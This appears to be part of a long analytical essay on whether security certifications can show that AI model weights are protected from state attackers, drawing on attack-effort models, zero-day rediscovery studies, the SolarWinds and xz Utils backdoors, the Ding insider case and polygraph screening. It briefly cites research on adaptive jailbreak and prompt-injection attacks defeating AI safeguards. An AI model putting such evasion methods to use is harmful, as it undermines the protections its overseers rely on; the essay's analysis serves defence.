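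An attacker can also study the test. An attacker who reads in a certificate that an exercise covered two data centres will look for a third, and can wait to see what the developer changes after the evaluators leave. Tests of safeguards on AI models have the same problem. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that stronger attacks, adapted to the defences, got past protections against jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its rules) and prompt injections (instructions hidden in text that the model reads).

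Engineers can learn from past earthquakes and metal fatigue because these hazards, unlike attackers, don't respond to defences. Strengthening a bridge does not move the fault beneath it, and inspecting a wing does not make its cracks grow faster afterwards. Engineers can also overload a part on purpose, and a beam that holds twice its working load will almost certainly hold the working load, because strain rises smoothly. Littlewood and Strigini observe that software lacks this continuity, since specific and unobvious combinations of events cause its failures. Surviving a large attack therefore doesn't guarantee surviving a small one, and a network that withstands a million automated login attempts can still fall to one well-chosen email.

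Because attackers choose their methods, multiplying the failure rates of defensive layers can also underestimate the risk. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of the eight layers on RAND's SL5 list fails against 10 percent of attacks. If the failures are independent, all eight fail together once in 100 million attacks. But if one attacker in a hundred holds administrator credentials that open every layer, the chance of getting through is at least 1 percent, a million times higher. Independence is hard to achieve even without an opponent. Littlewood and Strigini cite experiments in which separate teams wrote versions of the same program, so that one version could be right where another was wrong. This improved reliability, but by much less than independence would imply, partly because inputs hard for one team tend to be hard for the others.

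Littlewood and colleagues wondered whether the distinction between a malicious opponent and a perverse nature was too subtle to matter much. In either case, a system's owner sees inputs that nobody had thought of, so the owner might still treat attacks as random and be careful about the details. This reasoning fits an owner who faces many attackers with different ideas, but it fits much less well when one capable organisation is working on one target, because that organisation plans its inputs to surprise the owner.

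### Measuring effort instead of time

If attacks can't be treated as random trials, the method might still work with a different measure. Hours of operation mean little, because a computer that nobody attacks can go unbreached indefinitely. Littlewood and colleagues proposed measuring attackers' effort instead, which combines money, elapsed time, skill and experience. Effort also covers cases where time is irrelevant, such as a bribe, whose chance of success depends on its size. Reliability engineers estimate the probability that a system runs for t hours without failing. The security equivalent is the probability that it survives an attack of effort e, R(e) = P(E > e), where E is the effort the next breach will take.

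R(e), the probability that a system withstands attack effort e, is close to what a buyer of an SL4 or SL5 certificate wants to know, since RAND's attacker classes are roughly points on a scale of effort. It also separates how hard a system is to break from how hard anyone has tried, which a clean record does not. The shape of R(e) is an open problem. The chance of a breach per unit of effort should fall if attackers try their best ideas first and rise if they learn from their failures. Littlewood and colleagues thought these tendencies might cancel out, which would keep the chance constant and make the mathematics easy, but they had no data to show it. They also raised the possibility that some systems would never be breached, however much effort went into attacking them.

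Even a simple model gives an absurd result for model weights. If the chance of a breach per unit of effort is constant and the same for every attacker, only the total effort matters, not how attackers divide it. Suppose a developer fends off 100,000 amateurish operations that cost $10,000 each. Together they cost $1 billion, as much as the largest OC5 operation, so the developer could claim to have withstood the equivalent of a top-tier attack. Littlewood and colleagues noticed the implication that only total effort matters and asked whether it was reasonable. They advised that early work should stick to systems with modest security needs, because only those suffer enough breaches to study.

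### Students against a Unix network

*Data Collection for Security Fault Forecasting* (Olovsson, Jonsson and colleagues, 1993) describes a pilot experiment that the researchers believed was the first of its kind. They ran it at Chalmers University of Technology in Gothenburg, with help from Brocklehurst and Littlewood. They planned for 10 to 15 attackers, all final-year master's students in computer engineering who also spent their spare time on computers. The target was a working network of 22 Sun workstations with one shared file server, which other people went on using as normal. The students had ordinary user accounts and physical access to the workstations but not the server. The researchers planted no flaws, and the regular administrator kept up his normal, fairly modest monitoring.

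The experiment's design shows how hard it is to measure an attacker's effort. The researchers chose students of similar skill because they did not know how to account for expertise when measuring effort. The students reported their own activity, so the data depended on how accurate those reports were. The researchers also banned some kinds of attack to protect other users, which may have made the experiment less realistic. They called their aims modest and mainly wanted to find out whether such an experiment could work.

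Erland Jonsson and Tomas Olovsson used intrusion experiments to model how attackers behave. *An Empirical Model of the Security Intrusion Process* (1996) suggests that an attack has three phases. In the learning phase, attackers rarely succeed, and then mostly by luck. In the standard phase, they work through known methods and succeed much more often. In the innovative phase, they have used up the known methods and must devise their own, so their success rate drops again. Their 1997 paper, *A quantitative model of the security intrusion process based on attacker behavior*, reports that the times between breaches in the standard phase followed an exponential distribution. Engineers see the same pattern when failures arrive at a constant average rate, so ordinary reliability methods might apply to that phase.

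This is the best evidence for using the past record, and it may well hold for attackers RAND calls OC1 or OC2. People who work through published methods behave somewhat like a random process, so a developer could reasonably estimate how often they will get in. But the evidence concerns only the standard phase, and a top-tier attacker has little reason to stay there.

A low success rate in the innovative phase is not reassuring either, because the state can put in far more hours. Suppose each hour of this work has a one in a million chance of success. Fifteen students working 40 hours each would almost certainly achieve no breach, and the researchers could not tell that rate from zero. The 1,000 specialists of an OC5 operation, working 2,000 hours a year for three years, would put in 6 million hours. At the same constant rate, they would have over a 99 percent chance of at least one success.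 These figures are invented, but a study with real students could not produce better ones, because students can't buy secret flaws, recruit employees or intercept a shipment of hardware.

The method also needs breaches to measure the time between them. A vulnerable university network supplies them, but a system anywhere near SL5 would yield none, and the evaluator would be back to the zero-failure formula. Jonsson himself wrote, with the mathematicians Andersson and Asmussen in *An Attempt to Quantitative Modelling of Behavioural Security*, that a simple random time variable could not easily describe an attack, because people plan and reason strategically. They modelled the behaviour of the attacked system instead. One of their examples is a gatekeeping program that may contain a Trojan horse, a hidden function that eventually lets everyone in. They assume it triggers at random and tends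 to do so early, so the longer the program runs without incident, the likelier it is to be clean. An attacker who can choose when to trigger it would defeat that inference by waiting.

### How banks and insurers manage

Banks set aside money for fraud, and insurers sell cover against hacking. They can put numbers on these risks because ordinary cybercrime is so frequent. *Designing Organizations for Cyber Security Resilience* (2016) analyses 60,767 security incidents at one large US organisation over six years and two months, or about 27 a day. With that many events, next month's number is fairly predictable, and a change in criminal methods soon shows up in the data. Single events can still be disruptive. At a large internet company, patching Heartbleed, a flaw in widely used encryption software, took more than five security engineers a whole week.

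Littlewood and colleagues give the theoretical reason why past attacks can help predict later ones. When many attackers come one after another and each spends a little effort, an owner can treat the attacks as roughly random, even though every attacker is making choices. A bank also benefits because most criminals want money from anyone, so they move on when one victim becomes too difficult. A government that wants one particular model can't switch to another target, and better defences may only lead it to assign more people.

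A bank also learns about fraud, because money goes missing and customers complain. A developer may never learn that someone copied its weights, so it can't correct its estimate the way a bank can.

Even if none of these problems existed and a developer knew it had gone five years without a theft, with one serious attempt each year, the zero-failure formula would put the upper limit on next year's risk at 45 percent. An insurer could accept that uncertainty about one customer if it had thousands of similar ones and could raise its prices after a bad year. The companies whose weights a top-tier attacker would want are too few to spread the risk this way, especially because they share many suppliers and products. An insurer might still sell them a policy at a premium high enough to cover its uncertainty, but that premium would depend more on how much the insurer could afford to lose than on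 how well the developer could resist a state.

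## How many flaws unknown to the defender can an attacker be holding?

To price the risk of an attack by a state, an insurer would need to know how many working ways into the developer's systems the state already has. Many of these would be zero-days, which are flaws for which the product's maker has released no fix, usually because the maker doesn't know about them. An exploit is the code that uses a flaw to break in. Zero-days matter most against organisations that install every fix promptly, because attackers can get into the others through known flaws.

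No inspection can list the zero-days in a system. A scanner compares software with a catalogue of known flaws, which leaves out any that only an attacker knows. Experts can look for new flaws, but after the maker fixes the ones they find, any flaws they missed will remain. A red team can be given the access that a zero-day would provide, but that tests what happens after a break-in, not how likely one is.

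### Ten million hours against a thousand

Ross Anderson's *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001) uses a simple model to explain why a large defender can lose to a small attacker. It supposes that a product like Windows 2000 has one million bugs, and that finding any particular one takes an average of one billion hours of testing. The attacker, Paddy, works for the Irish Republican Army and wants a list of informers from a British Army computer. He has a day job, so he can test for only 1,000 hours a year. Brian, the defender, has the source code, dozens of PhDs and 10 million hours of testing a year.

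Paddy's 1,000 hours give him a one in a million chance of finding any particular bug. As there are a million bugs, he can expect to find one. Brian's 10,000,000 hours give him a 1 percent chance of finding any particular bug, so he finds about 10,000. The chance that Paddy's bug is among them is also 1 percent. Brian has done 10,000 times as much work and will still miss the bug that matters 99 times out of 100. (Anderson printed 100,000 bugs and 10 percent, which would take 100 million hours. Correcting the slip makes his argument stronger.)

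After ten years Paddy, the attacker, has about ten bugs. Brian, the defender, has a 9.5 percent chance of having found any particular one of them, so about nine are still unknown to him. He would need 693 million hours, or 69 years at his current pace, to have an even chance of finding Paddy's first bug.

Anderson considered several ways for the defender to escape these odds. If only 1 percent of bugs affected security, Paddy would need 100 volunteers to find one useful bug a year, but Brian's chance of having found it would still be 1 percent. A single repair might remove many bugs, for example if a new compiler eliminated every stack overflow, a common memory error. The security-critical part of the system might be small enough for testers to find all its bugs, though Anderson doubted that software companies would build it that way, because it would make application developers' work harder.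 The last two remedies work by leaving Paddy fewer bugs to find, which is also the main attraction of a verified kernel such as seL4.

A state has far more resources than Paddy, the attacker. Suppose the specialists in an OC5 operation spent all their 6 million hours over three years looking for flaws. If the product had 10,000 security-critical bugs, they could expect to find 60. Brian, the defender, would find about two of those 60 in the same three years.

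The model assumes that all bugs are equally hard to find and that people search independently. In practice, some flaws are easier to find than others, and testers share tools and habits, so two people will find the same flaw more often than the model predicts. The more often that happens, the less time an attacker's flaws are likely to stay secret.

### How long a secret flaw lasts

The best evidence on how long flaws stay secret comes from a private collection of exploits. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a RAND study, examined 207 exploits from a single research group, covering 2002 to 2016. Some researchers in the group, which was given the pseudonym BUSBY, had worked for states, and states used many of its products. Three analysts searched the public record for signs that an outsider had found each flaw, spending 30 to 45 minutes per flaw. They counted a flaw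 as exposed even if someone had only described it on a mailing list as an ordinary error.

On average, an exploit lasted 6.9 years after BUSBY discovered the flaw. A quarter lasted less than about 18 months and another quarter more than 9.5 years. Ablon and Bogart found no characteristic, such as the type of flaw or the platform, that was a statistically significant predictor of a long or short life, though their sample was small. A separate RAND study of publicly catalogued flaws, however, found that those in IT infrastructure had average life spans of about three years, longer than those in other categories of software.

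In a typical year, outsiders found and disclosed 5.76 percent of BUSBY's stock of flaws. The figure was 0.87 percent for a typical 90-day period and about 40 percent for the whole 14 years, so rediscovery can look rare or common depending on the period quoted.

The reported yearly rate of exposure is hard to reconcile with the average exploit lifetime of 6.9 years. If the risk of exposure is constant, about 13.5 percent of exploits should be exposed each year, more than twice the reported rate. The difference probably arises because Ablon and Bogart estimated the lifetime with a survival model fitted to 127 exploits but took the yearly rate as the median across one-year periods, which can be well below the average if a few years have many exposures. It seems safer to take the study as supporting a range of roughly 6 to 14 percent a year.

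BUSBY's stock may not resemble a state's. All the data came from one group, which withheld another 20 to 30 exploits as operationally sensitive, and those may have been among its best. Ablon and Bogart wanted to compare two rivals' stocks but had only one, so they substituted public discoveries for the other, which they called a "weak assumption". Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* (the VEP is the US government's process for deciding whether to disclose flaws it has found) also noted that the dataset was small and possibly idiosyncratic. It objected that critics of government secrecy mainly want to know how often a rival state secretly finds the same flaw, which the study didn't measure.

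That objection matters less for a certificate, because a developer needs to know how long an attacker can use a flaw before the supplier learns of it and issues a fix. Public disclosure comes close to that point, so RAND's measure suits the certifier better than it suits the debate it was designed for.

Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, found higher rates of rediscovery. They looked at 2,679 flaws, nearly all of high or critical severity, reported to four software projects, and counted how many someone else had independently reported.

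| Software | Flaws examined | Flaws with a second, independent report | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chrome | 1,798 | 195 | 10.8% |
| Android | 352 | 77 | 21.9% |
| Firefox | 472 | 66 | 14.0% |
| OpenSSL | 57 | 2 | 3.5% |
| All four | 2,679 | 340 | 12.7% |

These rates are probably too low for the kind of flaw they cover. Herr and colleagues could count second reports only between the first report and the public fix, because afterwards people have little reason to report the flaw again. Records are also incomplete. Two teams found the Heartbleed flaw in OpenSSL within days of each other, but the project's records credit only one of them.

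But these rediscovery rates are probably too high for flaws in a state's stock. Everyone in this dataset was looking for flaws to report, often with similar tools. Ablon and Bogart suggest that people who develop private exploits look for different flaws with different techniques, and one of their interviewees described searching the parts of a program that are "the most annoying" to examine. Bugcrowd, which runs programmes that reward people for finding flaws, told Herr and colleagues that outsiders rediscovered 16.9 percent of its most severe flaws but 28.1 percent of those one level below. Other people may therefore be least likely to find the flaws that are most useful to attackers.

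One small piece of evidence comes from exploits that a group called the Shadow Brokers leaked from the US National Security Agency's stock. Herr and colleagues write that only one of the five serious flaws in the leak, or 20 percent, had already been found and used by someone else. They warn against relying on this figure because nobody outside the agency knows what share of its stock leaked.

A certifier doesn't need to decide which rate is right. Suppose a state holds 20 zero-days in a developer's systems on the day of certification and adds no more. The table shows how many it would have left, on average, at three rates. The third treats the Android figure as a yearly rate, an assumption that favors the defender.

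| Share exposed each year | Left after one year | Left after five years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5.76% (BUSBY, typical year) | 18.8 | 14.9 |
| 13.5% (implied by BUSBY's average lifetime) | 17.3 | 9.7 |
| 21.9% (Android) | 15.6 | 5.8 |

Even at the highest rate of loss, most of the flaws would outlast a twelve-month certificate, and the attacker might need only one. A real state would also replace the flaws it lost. BUSBY typically took 22 days to build a working exploit once it had found a usable flaw. The certifier still doesn't know how many flaws the attacker started with, and I invented the figure of 20 only to show how quickly a stock shrinks.

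### Why the number caught is not the number held

Google publishes a yearly count of the zero-days it knows attackers have used. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) reports 90 in 2025, compared with 78 in 2024 and 100 in 2023. All 90 had fixes by the time Google published the count, so it measures how many zero-days attackers lost and leaves out any they still hold.

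To estimate attackers' stock of unknown flaws from this count of about 90, we would need to know what share of zero-day attacks defenders notice. Attackers used about 180 flaws if defenders notice half, and about 9,000 if defenders notice one in a hundred. Either total would still leave out flaws that attackers hold but have never used.

The share that defenders notice also varies between products. Google found 14 zero-days in edge devices, the routers and security appliances that connect a company's network to the internet, but thinks the true number is probably higher because most of these devices can't run intrusion-detection software. State espionage groups particularly favour these devices. Browsers accounted for less than 10 percent of the total, down sharply from 2021 and 2022. Charrier and colleagues attribute this partly to better protection, but also think attackers have become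 better at hiding. A lower count can therefore mean that attackers have fewer flaws or that defenders are missing more attacks.

### Estimating what nobody has found

Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, releasing them and seeing how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. The same method, called capture-recapture, can estimate the number of flaws in software. Suppose one team finds 60 flaws, a second team working separately finds 50, and 10 are on both lists. The second team found a sixth of the first team's flaws, so it presumably found about a sixth of all flaws, which makes the total about 300. The teams have found 100 different flaws, so about 200 remain.

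The method assumes that all flaws are equally easy to find. Suppose a product has 1,000 flaws. Each team has a 50 percent chance of finding each of the 100 easy ones and a 1 percent chance of finding each of the 900 hard ones. On average, each team finds 59 flaws, and about 25 are on both lists, nearly all of them easy. The formula gives a total of about 139. The teams have found 93, so they would estimate that about 46 remain, when the real number is 907. The method has mostly counted the easy flaws, but a state's specialists are likely to hold the hard ones.

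Other errors make the estimate too high. This happens when the two teams examine different parts of a program, because their lists will hardly overlap, and the error can be large. Updates that add new flaws between the two searches also raise the estimate.

Another approach is to track how fast people find flaws and estimate the total from the slowdown. According to Herr and colleagues, Andy Ozment did this for the BSD operating system in 2005. But discoveries also slow down when people lose interest in a product. Ablon and Bogart note that some flaws may last a long time only because nobody is looking for them any more.

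Estimates based on the size of a program are even less precise. Ablon and Bogart cite 3 to 20 bugs per 1,000 lines of code, and 10 to 100 times fewer after thorough review. For the 35 million lines of Windows 2000, that gives about 1,000 to 70,000 bugs after review. The experts they interviewed thought that 0.5 to 50 percent of the bugs that researchers trigger are useful for an attack. Multiplying the two ranges gives about 5 to 35,000 usable flaws. Experts have disagreed for years about whether flaws are scarce or plentiful, and this range is too wide to resolve the disagreement.

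### What changes when AI systems find the flaws

In 2026 AI systems began finding large numbers of serious software flaws. One was Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview, used in Project Glasswing, the company's effort to find flaws in important software so that defenders can fix them. These discoveries could mean that attackers are losing their stocks of unknown flaws, that software always had far more flaws than people thought, or that both sides now have a more powerful tool for finding them.

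A fix removes a flaw from an attacker's stock only if the attacker held that flaw. Nobody outside the intelligence services can check how many of the flaws found by AI were in a state's stock. The rediscovery studies predate these systems, so they don't measure how often AI finds the same flaws as a state's specialists. Rescorla (2005), in *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea*, doubted that finding flaws achieves much in the long run. Littlewood and Strigini measured diminishing returns from testing large systems, though AI may have postponed these by making it easier to look for less obvious flaws. Vendors may also struggle to handle the reports. Anderson joked that Brian, the defender in his example, would send Microsoft so many that it would start ignoring them. Someone still has to write each fix, and customers have to install it.

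There is stronger evidence that software had more flaws than people thought. If an AI system finds a serious flaw in code that hasn't changed since an earlier inspection, the inspection missed it. That weakens any certificate based on the inspection, even if nobody ever used the flaw. Each flaw that an old test missed suggests that the test was less severe, in Mayo's sense, than the evaluator assumed, so a pass should have raised confidence less. This applies only to flaws that could have helped an attacker reach the weights, and many serious flaws would not have.

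Charrier and colleagues expect that in 2026 AI will help attackers find flaws and build exploits faster, and help defenders find and fix flaws before anyone uses them. Anderson's model can show what happens if both sides speed up equally. The table uses his original figures and assumes that Brian immediately fixes every bug he finds.

| Speed-up for both sides | Bugs Paddy finds in a year | Chance that Brian has found any given one | Paddy's bugs that Brian has missed |
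| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1 | 1% | 1 |
| 10 times | 10 | 9.5% | 9 |
| 100 times | 100 | 63% | 37 |
| 1,000 times | 1,000 | 99.995% | fewer than 0.1 |

Speeding up both sides equally helps the attacker at first. Paddy's stock of bugs unknown to Brian grows until both work 100 times faster, then shrinks because Brian begins to run out of bugs to find. This gives some hope that AI could eventually favour defenders. But at 1,000 times the speed, Brian would have to fix nearly all of the million bugs within a year without introducing new ones. If some bugs are much harder to find than others, the turning point comes later for the hard ones, which a top-tier attacker is most likely to hold.

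All three interpretations could be partly true, and they affect an old certificate differently. If attackers are losing their stocks, a developer that installs the fixes is safer than when it was certified. If software always had more flaws, people trusted the certificate too much from the start. If both sides have better tools, the certificate may have been accurate when it was issued but be out of date now, because an OC3 budget buys a more capable attack when AI can do some of the searching. A certificate should therefore lapse when much better flaw-finding tools become available, even if its twelve months aren't over, and the developer should have to repeat the search with the new tools before renewing it.

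## Why do suppliers and insiders fall outside what a test can cover?

A certificate covers a named organisation, but the security of the weights also depends on the companies that supply the developer's chips and software and run its data centres, on volunteers who maintain open-source code, and on every contractor and employee whose login an attacker could use. The developer still depends on all of them even if it repeats the search for flaws with every new tool.

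Companies openly state what their certificates cover. SolarWinds, a Texas maker of software for managing computer networks, says its ISO 27001 certificate covers all its products and its major locations, and lists nine cities from Austin to Bengaluru. That scope is broad, but it doesn't extend to the customers who install the software or to the outside code that goes into it.

Product certificates are narrow in scope. In February 2019 Spain's National Cryptologic Centre (2019) certified version 3.0 of SolarWinds' Orion suite for the US government under Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating the security of IT products. The certificate applies only to that version, in the configuration the evaluators examined, and disclaims any warranty. The US Defense Department also put version 3.0 on its list of approved products, according to *SolarWinds Orion Suite v4.0 Undergoes Common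 Criteria Evaluation*, an announcement by the reseller DLT.

A year later, attackers added a backdoor, or hidden way in, to Orion's updates. The certificate remained accurate because the evaluators had examined an older version. Customers who installed every update promptly would have installed the backdoor too. They could have avoided it by staying on the certified version, but they would have missed a year of fixes.

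### Software that passed its checks

The attackers first broke into SolarWinds on 4 September 2019, according to TechTarget's *SolarWinds confirms supply chain attack began in 2019*. In October the company unknowingly shipped a version of its Orion software containing changes that it later concluded were a test of whether the intruders could insert code. The attackers began inserting the actual backdoor on 20 February 2020.

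The SolarWinds attackers inserted their code during the build, the step that turns source code into the program that customers run. A tool called Sunspot replaced one source file while the build was running, according to Nextgov's *The Hack Roundup* (2021). iTnews' *Researchers detail SolarWinds code injection attack* reports that the attackers wrote the code so that developers reading the source would not notice it and the build would not produce warnings. The inserted code was almost 4,000 lines long. SolarWinds then signed the finished file and sent it out through its normal update process.

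A digital signature proves that a file came from the signer and that nobody has altered it since. Both were true of the backdoored file. Microsoft's *Analyzing Solorigate* concluded that the attackers had probably inserted their code before the file was signed, and Tenable's *Solorigate* notes that a customer's operating system would therefore trust the file and raise no alarm. Checking the signature was the right precaution against tampering with the download, but it could not detect code inserted before signing.

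The attackers, still undetected, removed the backdoor from SolarWinds' systems in June 2020, but copies remained with customers. The company kept investigating other weaknesses in Orion and did not learn of the backdoor until 12 December, more than 15 months after the first break-in. The security firm FireEye discovered the backdoor when it uncovered a campaign of break-ins through Orion updates at public and private organisations around the world.

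xz Utils is a set of compression tools included in most versions of the Linux operating system. A volunteer using the name Jia Tan contributed useful code to the project for about two years and gained a share of control over it. Jia Tan then published two releases, on 24 February and 9 March 2024, that contained a backdoor, a hidden way into the remote-login service of some Linux systems.

These releases also passed the usual checks, and they came from a maintainer with the authority to publish them. Anyone who read the public code would have noticed little wrong, because the script that activated the backdoor was only in the packages offered for download, and the rest was disguised as test data. Test editions of several Linux systems had already adopted the new versions when Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, exposed the backdoor on 29 March, about five weeks after the first release. He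 had been investigating why logins were taking roughly half a second longer than they should.

Open source code probably helped here, since Freund could inspect the suspect package himself. But he was investigating a slowdown, and a more efficient backdoor might have gone undetected for much longer.

Each attack suggests a check that would have caught it. Two teams could build the same source code on separate machines and compare the results, which would expose a file swapped on one of the machines. Someone could compare every download package with the public code. A certifier should ask for both checks, but defenders usually learn which comparison matters after an attack.

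A red team working for an AI developer couldn't have rehearsed either attack in full. To imitate SolarWinds, it would have had to break into a software company that hadn't hired it and send malicious updates to that company's other customers. It could stage a milder version by asking the developer to install a doctored update, but, as with a simulated zero-day, that wouldn't show how likely a real supplier compromise is. Both attacks also exposed many organisations at once, which gave many people a chance to notice, but a state that wanted one developer's weights could try to get a supplier's doctored update sent to that developer alone.

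### Other companies' people

Anthropic gave about 50,000 people access to its models through platforms where they rated and tested the models' answers. Outside vendors vetted these people, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), which cites the company's August risk report. In April 2026, an outsider's tip led Anthropic to discover that a few contractors had exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, a code that lets software use a model. The key gave them access to models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable.

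The contractors did not get any weights, and Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, but the path had been open for several weeks. The company's February risk report had not counted these platforms as a risk, and Anthropic now thinks it more likely that there are similar problems it doesn't know about. A certificate based on the February list of risks would have omitted the platforms too.

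Data-centre operators are harder to leave out, because their machines hold the weights. In the dispute over Anthropic's ASL-3 wording, one participant defended the operators by citing Amazon's Nitro system, which Amazon designed to keep its own staff from reaching customers' data. The security consultancy NCC Group had reviewed the design and found no gaps that would undermine the claim. Anthropic's critic replied that attackers with unlimited access to the hardware have a long record of defeating such protections, and the enclave attacks of 2025 support him. An independent review of a supplier is still useful, and a developer's certificate could require one, but it covers only one layer of one supplier's system, and the chips underneath come from another company.

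### Why nobody can rehearse a betrayal

Employees have more direct access to the weights than any supplier, and a state can pay them, deceive them or threaten their families. To measure how often these methods work, an evaluator would have to try them on real staff. Offering real bribes would be legally risky, and making credible threats would be indefensible. A milder test, such as a fake recruiter asking for confidential documents, would not show how staff would respond to a real bribe or threat.

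Even if randomly chosen employees all sincerely refused to help an attacker, that would be weak evidence that the organization could resist a foreign intelligence service, because the service would not choose at random. It would look for an employee with gambling debts or with parents living within its reach, and it might need only one.

Betrayal is also hard to recognise as it happens, because the job allows most of what the insider does. Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, had legitimate access to confidential information about the company's AI computing systems. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024) lists Google's protections. Staff needed badges to enter buildings and two-factor authentication to log in, and the company monitored and logged certain data transfers. Automated tools and analysts compared badge records with login locations, and only employees whose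 work required the most sensitive files could open them. Prosecutors had some reason to describe all this favourably, since US law protects a trade secret only if its owner took reasonable steps to keep it secret. Still, an auditor with a list of controls would probably have approved most of these protections.

According to the indictment, Ding copied text from Google's files into the Notes application on his company laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. He moved more than 500 files this way between May 2022 and May 2023. Late in 2023, while he was in China promoting a company he had founded there, a colleague scanned his badge at the office to make it look like he was at work. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* identifies the colleague as an intern.

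Google caught a further upload in December 2023. Ding told an investigator that he wanted evidence of his own work, and he signed a statement that he had deleted everything. On 29 December, The Wire China reports, Google's security staff received a tip about his business activities in Beijing. They checked his activity logs and found the earlier uploads, 19 months after the first one. The logs had recorded those uploads, but nobody had connected them with a theft until the tip.

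A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts, finding insufficient evidence that Ding knew or intended that the Chinese government would benefit, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The trade-secret convictions stood, and on 1 September Chhabria sentenced him to a year in prison less one day, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, 2026).

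Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. On 19 October the US State Department sanctioned his start-up, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, and MiraclePlus, a Chinese investment firm that it accused of financing the start-up. MiraclePlus denies investing, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case* (2026).

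Ding took documents about chips and software, which pass easily through a note-taking application. Terabytes of weights would not pass so easily, and a limit on outgoing bandwidth would probably have stopped anyone who tried. His case is therefore better evidence about research know-how than about weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues asked experts about know-how, and the experts rated recruitment, careless conversation and similar human routes as highly feasible for every class of attacker, including amateurs. An attacker who wants the weights might gain more from an insider who can switch off a control than from one who carries out files.

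### Ten spies among ten thousand

If nobody can test whether staff would betray a developer, the developer might try to find those who already have. The US National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) examined lie detector screening for the Department of Energy's laboratories and similar government sites. Its committee imagined 10,000 employees, 10 of them spies, and a lie detector more accurate than the research gave reason to expect.

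When the test is set to catch 80 percent of spies, it flags 8 of the 10. It also flags 16 percent of the 9,990 loyal employees, or 1,598 people. About one in 200 of the resulting 1,606 suspects is a spy. The committee also calculated the results for a stricter threshold for failing someone.

| Setting of the test | Employees flagged | Spies among them | Spies who pass |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Catches 80 percent of spies | 1,606 | 8 | 2 |
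| Keeps false alarms to about 40 | 41 | 2 | 8 |

The stricter setting classifies more than 99.5 percent of employees correctly, but declaring all 10,000 loyal without any test would be right 99.9 percent of the time.

Doctors also screen large populations with imperfect tests, but the committee pointed out that they usually have a more accurate follow-up test for patients who test positive, and no such test existed for people who failed the polygraph. It also warned that people can learn to alter the physical responses the machine measures, and that people who pose major security threats have the motive and resources to do it well. It thought the polygraph might deter some people and prompt others to confess, but feared that managers who believed in the test would relax other precautions.

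The study is more than twenty years old and concerns one machine, but the arithmetic applies to any screening method, including software that looks for unusual behaviour in staff logs. For half the flagged employees to be spies, a method that still caught 8 of the 10 spies could raise only 8 false alarms among the 9,990 loyal employees, a rate of 0.08 percent. That is 200 times lower than the rate in the committee's example. A developer would struggle to show that its software performed this well, because measuring how many spies it catches would require testing it on a good number of confirmed spies.

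### Leaving some attackers out of the promise

Company policies handle these difficulties by excluding the people who cause them. Anthropic's ASL-3 commitment excludes state programmes aimed specifically at the company, as well as employees with access to the systems that process the weights. The exclusions are honest, and they let the company make a promise it has a chance of keeping. A careful buyer can also see from them which protection is missing.

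Such a certificate has some value against a state, but less than a buyer might expect. Suppose, for illustration, that a state has a 30 percent chance of stealing the weights over the network, 20 percent through a supplier and 20 percent through an insider. If it tries each route once and the outcomes are independent, it succeeds about 55 percent of the time. If the developer had a perfect, certified network defence, the state would still succeed 36 percent of the time. In practice the improvement would be smaller, because the state would move its network attackers to the other two routes.

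If a certificate excludes thieves who work for a state, the parties might also disagree after a theft about whether the exclusion applied. Ding's employer, the FBI and federal prosecutors all investigated him, and a court heard the case for 11 days. The judge still found too little evidence to conclude that he knew or intended that a government would benefit. A developer could face the same question with far less evidence.

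### What fewer people and two-person rules achieve

The best reply is that a developer doesn't have to know who is disloyal if no single person can do much damage. It can divide its work into compartments so that few people can reach the weights, and require two people to approve any access. An auditor can check this by counting the names on the access list, inspecting the approval records and trying to open the storage with one person's credentials. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues make compartments the central principle of their own levels for protecting know-how. Weights are easier to compartmentalise because they can stay on a few servers, while know-how is also in documents, conversations and people's heads.

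Compartments also make screening much more useful. If 50 people can reach the weights and one is a spy, the committee's lie detector would flag about nine people on average, few enough for a company to investigate properly.

The effect on recruitment is also large. The table uses an assumed 5 percent chance that a state could recruit any given employee, independently of the others.

| People with access | Chance that at least one is recruitable | Chance that at least two are |
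| --- | --- | --- |
| 200 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 50 | 92% | 72% |
| 20 | 64% | 26% |
| 10 | 40% | 9% |

For a company with 200 people on the list, the two-person rule achieves almost nothing in this model, because the state can still recruit two of them. For a company with 10, the rule cuts the risk from 40 percent to 9 percent. In practice the state would also have to get both recruits on duty together, which would lower the risk further. But the 5 percent is invented, and measuring the real figure would require trying to recruit the staff. An auditor can therefore certify the first column but not the other two.

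The access list may also be longer than it looks, because it should include the administrators who can change it, the programmers who maintain the software that enforces the two-person rule, and any supplier who can update that software. Jia Tan had no access to anyone's servers but came close to getting into a great many of them.

The second person also has to take the job seriously. The intern who scanned Ding's badge as a favour defeated a control that relied on colleagues not doing such favours, whatever the intern understood about it. Two people who have shared night shifts for a year may approve each other's requests without looking. An auditor can find signs of this, such as approvals granted within a second or two, but a recruit who knows about the audit would wait a little longer before approving.

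Vetting might reduce the share of employees whom a state could recruit. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect their top two levels to require vetting to government standards, along with limits on researchers' travel and communication, and they doubt that developers could do all this without government help. A company can check references and criminal records, but it has no lawful way to see a foreign intelligence service's list of contacts. A government might know a few of those names but would be unlikely to share them with an auditor.

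## If model weights were copied in silence, would anyone know?

Suppose a state does recruit an employee, and the employee copies the weights to a disk. The original files stay where they were, and the model goes on answering customers as before. Because nothing is missing, the developer has to catch the copying as it happens or find traces of it afterwards.

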